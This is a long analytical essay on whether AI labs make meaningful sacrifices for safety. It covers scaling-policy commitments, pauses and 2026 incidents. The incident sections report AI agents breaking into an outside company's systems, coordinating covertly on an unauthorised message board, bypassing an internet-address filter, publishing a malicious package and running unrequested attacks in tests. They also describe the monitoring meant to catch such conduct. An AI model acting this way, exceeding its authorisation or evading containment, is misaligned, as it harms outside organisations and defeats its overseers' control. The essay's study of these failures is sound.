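In 2026, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, offered the bleakest explanation of labs' safety spending. Ruthenis compared a lab to a monster with some shallow instincts towards responsibility. In this account, the instincts are real, and the lab often follows them because doing so usually requires little sacrifice. But it overrides any instinct that would seriously reduce its power or its ability to advance capabilities.

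This can happen without anyone lying. Ruthenis allows that a lab's leaders may sincerely believe in its mission and that many of its staff mean well. But Ruthenis argues that their idea of what is responsible shifts to fit whatever the lab does, and that those who can't go along with it leave or lose their jobs.

This predicts that labs will do a lot of safety work, some of it expensive in absolute terms, but won't give even a promising project the resources it needs if that would take much away from making models more capable. Ruthenis cites a good example, the Superalignment team's compute.

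It is hard to decide in advance what counts as a small sacrifice, so anyone who already accepts the theory can say that whatever a lab funds must have been too small a sacrifice to matter. Ruthenis partly deals with this by asking for counterexamples in which a lab made a meaningful sacrifice for safety and did not get better publicity or a better product in return.

Ruthenis could think of one candidate, Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over how the military could use its models. Ruthenis expected Anthropic to give way or suffer for refusing, but would have reason to think better of it if it lost the partnership at great cost and remained a frontier lab. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. It remained one of the leading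 labs. The cost is less clear, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. The institute's reviewers also criticised the military work Anthropic did do. The case counts somewhat against Ruthenis's view but does not meet the test.

One participant in the discussion mentioned the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman, which showed that people inside a lab can act against its growth. Another said that Ruthenis's description would fit public-spirited policies at almost any powerful organisation. If that is true, it makes the prediction about AI labs more plausible.

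A third suggested that labs could support laws binding them to their own voluntary commitments. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that, among other things, protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Ruthenis could reply that protecting whistleblowers costs a lab little. Decisions to pause or delay a model are a harder test, because a lab can lose time as well as money.

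### What five per cent can buy

A lab employee replied that Ruthenis was broadly right about the limits on safety work but too pessimistic about what it could achieve within them. People who build more capable models are short of time above all, because many steps have to happen one after another, so they hate it when a safety review delays a release. They mind losing 5 per cent of their compute much less, and they mind a team that does good work without getting in their way even less.

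An invented example shows why the difference could be large. Suppose the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute available. A lab that gave 5 per cent of its compute to safety would need about nine extra days to do a year's capability research, while a single safety review could delay a release by a month. At Anthropic's scale, that 5 per cent would be worth about $900m a year. If the lab gave 20 per cent, the research delay would grow to about six weeks, and its capability researchers might object much more strongly.

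The employee concluded that both sides could gain from such a trade, because safety researchers would get more resources than they could find almost anywhere else and the lab would get some good publicity. A critic answered that if safety staff never slow a release, the company has paid to protect its public image. The critic pointed out that the Superalignment team was dissolved after it claimed enough resources to affect the schedule. The employee replied that a trade can benefit both sides even if each gives something up, but agreed that this one is worthwhile only if the researchers do good work, which is difficult.

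The employee and Ruthenis both expect a lab to spend generously on safety in absolute terms, keep it to a modest share of total spending, and resist anything that delays its models. They disagree about whether that share can fund research that makes a catastrophe less likely. Spending figures can't settle this, because it depends on how good the research is and whether alignment needs the delays that labs resist. If Kosoy's theory-first view is right, even a well-funded team may run out of time.

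The Superalignment episode doesn't fit the employee's account well, because the team was asking for compute, not a delay. The employee called the episode "very unfortunate" and blamed it on the fight over the board, but this explanation is weaker if the compute shortage began before the fight, as one of Kahn's sources said. The employee also thought that even a purely self-interested OpenAI would have done better to keep its promise, or to promise less, because the bad publicity hurt it more than breaking the promise helped.

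### Commercial value, foresight and reputation

Another participant in the interpretability discussion thought that much of what labs call alignment or safety serves commercial ends and does little to prevent an AI takeover. But for staff whose stated aim is to prevent a takeover, the participant guessed that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding. The participant also thought that commercial incentives influence even these researchers, sometimes without their noticing, because useful work gets more support from the company.

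The guess is based on personal experience and on what the teams tend to work on. If it is right, the researchers studying takeover risk would lose some support when their results stopped helping products, but most of the money would remain. The Future of Life Institute asked for separate headcounts for product safety and longer-term research, which would help test the guess. Without those numbers, the 127 papers the institute counted show only that labs publish on extreme risks.

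Foresight might be one reason for the other half. A lab that treats safety research as an investment should spend on it before problems arise and protect long-term research when money or compute is short. It also has some reason to keep valuable results private, since rivals could use them for free.

A lab that funds safety to attract talent or reassure regulators should prefer work that outsiders can see, such as papers, fellowships and grants. The institute could also count these activities most easily, so its data may make this motive look more important than it is. Publication is also ambiguous evidence of motive, because a lab that wanted the whole industry to be safer would publish too.

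Concern for its reputation should also make a lab keep its public promises, at least when people would find out if it broke them. If OpenAI broke one in 2024, the public might not have found out. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. But employees who feared losing valuable shares might have kept quiet anyway, which would have made it easier for OpenAI to break a promise.

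If labs fund safety to reassure regulators, their efforts should follow political pressure. Their written policies show some sign of this. Five companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. At the same time, four of them weakened earlier promises to halt development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that voluntary safeguards had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. But policies don't measure spending, because a company can write a fuller framework to comply with a law and keep the same number of people working on alignment.

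The accounts are easiest to tell apart when compute is scarce. A lab investing in solving future problems would protect its long-term research, while one concerned with its reputation would protect whatever it had promised in public. A lab guided by commercial value would keep its product-safety staff and cut researchers whose work had no use yet. Ruthenis would expect safety work to lose out whenever it seriously competed with capabilities work. The employee would expect a safety team to keep a modest share of compute as long as it didn't delay anyone else's work.

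OpenAI faced such a choice in 2023 and 2024, when it turned down requests from a long-term research team it had publicly promised to support. That counts against foresight and reputation as OpenAI's main motives in that period, and it fits both Ruthenis's account and the commercial one. But this is only one case, and it happened during an unusual fight over who would run the company. Quarterly figures for safety's share of compute at several labs would be much better evidence.

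## Do labs stop when a safety check fails?

A lab that follows Kosoy's loop must wait until its current model has passed validation before looking for the next advance. Labs seem to mind delay more than expense, so this rule is a good test of Ruthenis's prediction that they drop safety work once it seriously slows them down. Until 2026, the public evidence was mostly written promises. That year Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise, and later both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

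### Promises to pause

Labs added their own versions of the rule to their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first, in September 2023. It was modeled on biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens. For each AI Safety Level, or ASL, Anthropic (2023) described what a model could do and what protections the company needed before training or releasing it. A model would reach ASL-3, for example, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic would then have to make the model hard to steal, and would release it only if thorough testing by experts found no risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment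 of new models".

Other companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting release in nine and for halting development in eight. OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds: a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development". But the chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

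Under Kosoy's rule, a lab stops if its model isn't aligned, whereas under most of the frameworks it stops if a model has a dangerous capability and the lab lacks the safeguards to match. A misaligned model that is too weak to do severe harm may therefore not trigger any response, even though the lab will build its next model on it. Google DeepMind's framework does list misalignment among its risks, and xAI's covers loss of control. One of xAI's conditions for release is that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, but a model could meet that condition and still be far from aligned in Kosoy's sense.

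Supporters argued that a promise to pause would make safety commercially valuable. When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that a pause would give it a direct incentive to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". Nick Joseph, the company's head of training, said in 2024 that someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when Anthropic would reach ASL-3. The team's work was due when a model reached that capability level rather than on a set date, and they worried about holding up the whole company.

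Suppose a new model would earn $500m a month and its safeguards are three months late. If the company keeps its promise to wait for them, the delay costs $1.5bn, so managers have a strong reason to start on the safeguards early. This could partly close the gap between what safety is worth to a lab and what it is worth to the public. But the same $1.5bn gives managers a reason to avoid finding a dangerous capability, or to change the policy. Joseph conceded that the policy relied heavily on good faith inside the company, and thought that very strict requirements would ultimately need regulation. He also worried that testers might fail to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

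There is some evidence that the incentive worked. Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests to meet its ASL-3 standard, and applied that standard from May 2025 although it wasn't certain that its model had crossed the threshold. But it could do this at a reasonable cost, so the episode doesn't show what the company would have done if the safeguards had taken another year.

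### When others can copy an advance

Even a lab that always stopped when a safety check failed would protect the public only if nobody else continued with the same advance. Kosoy therefore wants the lab to keep each new capability secret until it has finished the loop, unless government policy restrains everyone else.

She doubts that labs can keep such secrets. Nondisclosure agreements with departing employees are hard to enforce, because a company may never learn that someone has broken one, and the technical details change as they pass from person to person. She contrasts labs with military and government bodies that handle classified information.

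Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, offer one way to estimate how long a lab has to fix a model before others catch up. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 these models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. If a lab released a new model and then needed six months to repair its alignment, developers everywhere might have a comparable model for the last two months. A lab that didn't release the model would have longer, since others couldn't study it or train on its answers.

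The lag is only rough evidence for Kosoy's argument, because it doesn't show how the followers caught up. They may have used leaked knowledge, published papers or the closed model's answers, or made the same discovery themselves. Better security would help prevent leaks but not independent discovery, for which her only other remedy is government policy. Open models may also trail by more than four months in the abilities that make a system dangerous. Still, a short lag means a lab cannot count on having a year or two to finish a difficult repair, however it loses its lead.

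A change to Anthropic's security promises gives some support to Kosoy's doubts. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its ASL-3 protections, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing one, and that few employees could steal one. This is a reasonable answer for weapons misuse, but it is less reassuring about an employee who takes a training method to a competitor, because the method may be worth more than the model.

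A company acting alone may not be able to achieve stronger security. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, a lab may ask what its own protections achieve. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that the frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly measure risk relative to competitors.

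In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could excuse its own, and it could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, however, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

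OpenAI added a competitor clause with stricter conditions in April 2025. The company must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released or developed such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and say publicly what it has done. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements well. A lab struggles to measure even its own model's abilities, and its competitors don't disclose all their safeguards. Some risks also grow with each additional unsafe model. If each of six models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 5.9 per cent. The argument that one more unsafe model makes no difference is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist may need only one. Even then, it holds only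 if the terrorist knows which model to use, can switch to it, and gains nothing from using two together.

They describe two ways the clauses could erode standards. One careless company might cause all the others to lower their safeguards at once. Or each company might accept a small increase in risk, and the increases might accumulate. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by a tenth, it would rise by 77 per cent overall, although no single decision looked serious. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

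Because open-weight models are only about four months behind, a lab that wanted to use such a clause might soon have an excuse. Anyone who can modify a model can try to remove its safeguards, so the best open model will often be fairly capable and poorly protected. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor limits how far it could relax its safeguards, but that promise would be easy to keep if the competitor's model had almost no protection.

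### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) described the company's promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy, and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. The version in force until early 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

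Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but stronger security and convincing arguments that powerful models won't cause a catastrophe are now mostly recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

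Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. Its working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
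- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good.

Neither condition applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless or won't reveal its precautions. A lab is most tempted to skip a repair in that situation, and the policy leaves Anthropic free to continue. The conditions would still require a company with a large lead to use it for safety. But Anthropic would have to know a good deal about its competitors before either condition could bind it.

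Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It also thought the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide.

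Anthropic's main argument was that the risk depends on what all developers do. If one lab paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic concedes in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise in anticipation of a conflict between safety and its competitive position.

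Anthropic has replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They reason that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either fall behind or invoke its competitor clause, which would have encouraged it to understate the extra risk it was causing. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They still worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

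Critics were less forgiving about the old promise to pause. In the discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant reported that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the earlier policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. The participant argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that in his earlier writing he had put his hopes in regulation and had mentioned escape clauses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi described outsiders who concluded that labs' safety commitments were now worthless.

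Karnofsky also wrote, in his account of the original goals, that the policies could make companies hurry with safeguards even if they weren't ironclad, because missing a published standard would be embarrassing. That may be true when a company is close to meeting the standard, but it is much less convincing for a pause that could cost billions of dollars, and embarrassment didn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise.

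The episode also shows a problem with Kosoy's rule. Anthropic found that if declaring a danger obliges a company to stop, its staff have a reason to doubt the danger. Staff at a lab that followed the loop strictly would have the same reason, because the lab decides whether its own model has failed. The rule would work better if someone without a stake in the next model ran the validation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

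Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and began to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

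As a test of the incrementalist plan, how the attack was discovered matters as much as the attack itself. A company outside the lab disclosed the failure first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the lab's monitoring system didn't cover all training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later said that the safeguards on the lab's products at the time would have prevented the incident.

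That claim is a defence of the products, but it fits Kosoy's charge rather well, because customers' use called for stronger protection than OpenAI's own research had. Some of the difference has an innocent explanation, since a test of the worst a model can do may have to run without the training and filters that make it refuse. But such a test needs stronger containment to compensate, which these agents didn't have.

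OpenAI responded by immediately barring its frontier models from research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

### OpenAI's August pause

A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own tests, it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

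On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen the closed environments where models train and to monitor more of the work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, and many other jobs waited until staff had moved them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and tests continued, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

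OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

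OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. The process took 27 days from the first warning to release. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards for other customers might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

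By OpenAI's measurements, the repair had worked. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking exercise that had led to the July attack, and left shortcuts through the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to take them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of a set of disguised requests for harmful hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model.

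Astra did worse in an outside test. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at hacking, so some of the difference may come from attacks that the earlier model attempted but failed to complete. Even so, Astra passed the test based on the last incident but did badly on a different test of much the same fault, which Kosoy's rule would have required OpenAI to go back and repair.

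### Anthropic's halted evaluations

Anthropic had its own incidents, including the malicious software package that Mythos 5 published during a security exercise. The company disclosed the first of these on 30 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside parties. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

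The pause covered only part of Anthropic's work. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after that announcement and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Both releases are consistent with a real pause, since lower-risk training could safely continue and a finished model doesn't need the environments that trained it. But they make it hard to tell how much the pause delayed Anthropic's products. Anthropic also lowered its confidence in its models' alignment at about this time, and didn't treat that as a reason to stop releasing stronger ones.

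### September, and the model OpenAI shelved

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter meant to limit which internet addresses it could look up, and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. Within days it announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

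OpenAI set no end date for the stop and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. As worded, the stop did not cover less capable models or work without tools, but it was broader than the one in August. It came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under new security requirements. Those requirements had not prevented another escape, though this time OpenAI reacted within days.

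Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision on 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's leading released model.

### Did the checks work?

An incrementalist can say that the plan predicts these events. Warning signs appeared while people could still recover from them, labs stopped some of their work, and the next round had better monitoring. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best case for this view, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over an alignment fault found in internal tests. A lab that counted a model as aligned whenever it was good enough to sell might have released Astra with a monitor attached. The August delay also followed from OpenAI's own tests and published framework, before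 anyone outside the company had reported harm from the model.

A critic can answer that the broad changes came only after models had attacked or probed real systems. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic halted its evaluations after discovering that Claude had broken into other organisations. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests when OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny, and releasing it could have led to another scandal, so holding it back may have been good business. By Ruthenis's standard, a counterexample must involve a sacrifice that doesn't improve the lab's publicity or product, and either benefit is hard to rule out here.

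The length of the pauses matters too. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a lab that stopped all progress for two weeks would fall about 8 per cent behind where it would have been. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it probably lost less, though it hasn't published enough to calculate how much. Two weeks is also only about a ninth of closed models' lead over open ones. A lab would find it much harder to stop for a repair that took six months.

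These facts rule out the simplest version of Kosoy's charge, that labs never stop for anything that doesn't hurt sales, but they don't show that labs follow her rule. In August OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. When it restarted the run, it said new safety and security requirements were in place but didn't say what evidence of alignment it had required. Better security is a sensible way to avoid another incident like the Hugging Face one, but a well-contained model can still be misaligned. No lab has said it stopped looking for more capable designs until it had a validated repair.

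The September pause could become better evidence for the incrementalists if OpenAI said when it ended, which tests the models had to pass, and whether outsiders had checked the results. If research on stronger models continued without tools throughout the pause, that would support the critics' reading.

### Calls to pace development

By September the labs were saying openly that none of them could slow down enough alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. The other two would give a lab more time, but they need partners. The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* likewise treats the pace as something one lab can't control alone.

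Anthropic had used the same reasoning in February to withdraw its promise, but Amodei drew a more demanding conclusion from it. If a lab can't safely stop alone, it can either continue or try to get others to stop with it. Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic was not pressing for strong regulation as hard as its own argument required. Amodei's proposal, made seven months after the company changed its policy, partly addresses that complaint.

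Sam Altman agreed that development needs to be paced and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back one model by itself, but it doesn't resolve Anthropic's worry that competitors might take the lead during a longer pause.

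Outside evaluators could help with both problems. With enough access and the freedom to publish, they could judge whether a model had failed without a stake in when the next one was ready. They could also tell competitors whether a pause was real. This would matter to any agreement, because a lab that suspects others of continuing in secret has little reason to wait. But evaluators alone wouldn't oblige anyone to stop. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

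## Does partial safety make a later catastrophe more likely?

Kosoy accuses labs of stopping their safety work too early, which leaves dangerous faults in place. Other critics think such work can leave people worse off than if labs had done less of it. It might speed up AI development by making AI more useful. It might fix the faults that make leaders cautious while hidden ones remain. Or it might delay the first serious failure until AI is powerful enough to do far more harm.

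### Safety work that speeds up AI

In *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a writer who goes by plex suspects that interpretability research also advances AI capabilities. plex compares it to the space race, which took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak. That figure surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, a researcher who can see inside a model may also notice where it is inefficient, and a lab can use that knowledge to build a stronger one. plex's example is Hyena, a more efficient design for language models, whose developers drew on interpretability benchmarks.

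One researcher replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. The researcher gave Hyena little weight, because a paper that introduces a technique is poor evidence that the technique is good. Someone else answered that the work of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had shaped how a great many people think about deep learning and probably improved their decisions about building models. They compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which helps research even though nobody can trace a particular result to it. The first researcher thought the most important intuitions had come from elsewhere.

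Such diffuse influence is hard to measure, and the same argument would count against almost any good explanation of how deep learning works. But the researcher also expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improves, so the lack of clear cases so far is only somewhat reassuring.

Critics have a better example in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the work. Christiano thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems before they had put basic solutions into practice. He also argued that few people will listen to a warning about a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, and that several more ambitious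 proposals use the same ingredients as RLHF.

He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thought that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly once they saw their mistake. He expected most useful safety research to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he preferred that AI reach that point gradually.

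A critic commenting on Christiano's post thought ChatGPT alone had advanced AI as much as about $10bn of extra investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and built for conversation, and because people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought training on good example dialogues instead would have had a very similar effect.

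Christiano and the critic were closer than they had seemed, because the critic put total investment in AI at $200bn to $500bn a year, which made an extra $10bn 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought the extra $10bn did three to five times as much per dollar to speed up AI as other investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

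Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided some evidence for the critic's view. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic considered the result commercially unviable. If the guess was right, example dialogues were a poor substitute for RLHF. Even so, a delay of a few weeks is short compared with the years that Kosoy's theoretical programme might need. On Christiano's figures, RLHF did more harm than good only if it taught safety researchers very little.

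### If careful people refuse

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that safety researchers should not work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind because their methods help these companies turn models into products. Ellen adds that a serious-looking safety programme helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours replied that working at one of these labs can be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role outside safety.

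A commenter asked what refusing the job would change, since somebody less skilled and less concerned about safety would take it. Ellen answered that one refusal might achieve little, but that if a whole community withdrew its endorsement, people would see that the labs' work needed restricting.

Less careful developers could also take the place of a whole lab. 80,000 Hours had suggested that today's labs might keep less cautious projects out of the field by moving faster. Ellen pointed out that each of three competing labs could use this argument against the others, and asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects.

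*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues almost the opposite, that safety research slows down the wrong labs. Without regulation, only cautious labs adopt new safeguards. Reckless labs then pull ahead, attract more investment, and use their stronger models to improve even faster. The author thinks the weakest premise is that caution slows a lab down, and accepts that businesses might prefer to buy from safer labs.

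Each complaint could be right about a different kind of safety work. RLHF improved the product, so even a reckless lab had a reason to copy it. A month of extra audits, however, delays a careful lab but not its rivals. The author proposes spending more on advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research, so that every lab has to meet the same standard.

### Fixing the faults that people can see

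In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on safety research improving the product. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI until it is solved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may deploy the AI while the problem is still unsolved.

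Suppose a lab will deploy a powerful system once it has fixed the legible problems, meaning those that are obvious to decision-makers. Fixing these will take two years, but the illegible problems need three years of research, so the lab deploys the system a year too early. If extra researchers fix the legible problems in one year, the lab deploys it two years too early. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing a catastrophe. He thinks making an illegible problem obvious to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it, because they would then wait for a solution.

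Chatbot users are unlikely to complain about two of the problems Dai lists in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*: AI systems that are very good at coordinating might concentrate resources and power in a few hands, and AI may need to be competent at philosophy before people can safely rely on it for safety research.

Several readers doubted that leaders would stop even for a problem they understood. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200m contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders won't wait, fixing visible problems does less harm than Dai fears, because those problems weren't delaying releases anyway. But exposing hidden problems would also achieve less than he hopes. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a visible fault can sometimes delay a release, so Dai's assumption that leaders will wait is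 at least partly right.

Dai mentions another objection, suggested by Christiano's work: researchers may have to solve a visible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can solve a more obscure one, such as aligning much stronger models. Dai replied that even more obscure problems might be safer and more valuable to work on. Another reader pointed out that legibility comes in degrees, and that working on a half-understood problem often helps other people understand it.

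One commenter worried more about fixes that make hidden problems worse than about false confidence. The main example was RLHF. Wentworth had pointed out that training on ratings can favour faults that the raters overlook. Christiano had already answered a similar complaint, arguing that researchers can still train models without RLHF to see what it covers up, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers. He also thought that without RLHF, developers would have hidden the same symptoms with cruder fixes.

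### Safety scores that rise with capability

A lab could also appear to make AI safer when it had only made it more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They collected models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and found the single combination that best separated strong models from weak ones, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models. They used this combination to rank the models by capability, then correlated that ranking with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks, which were scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are reversed.

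| Benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
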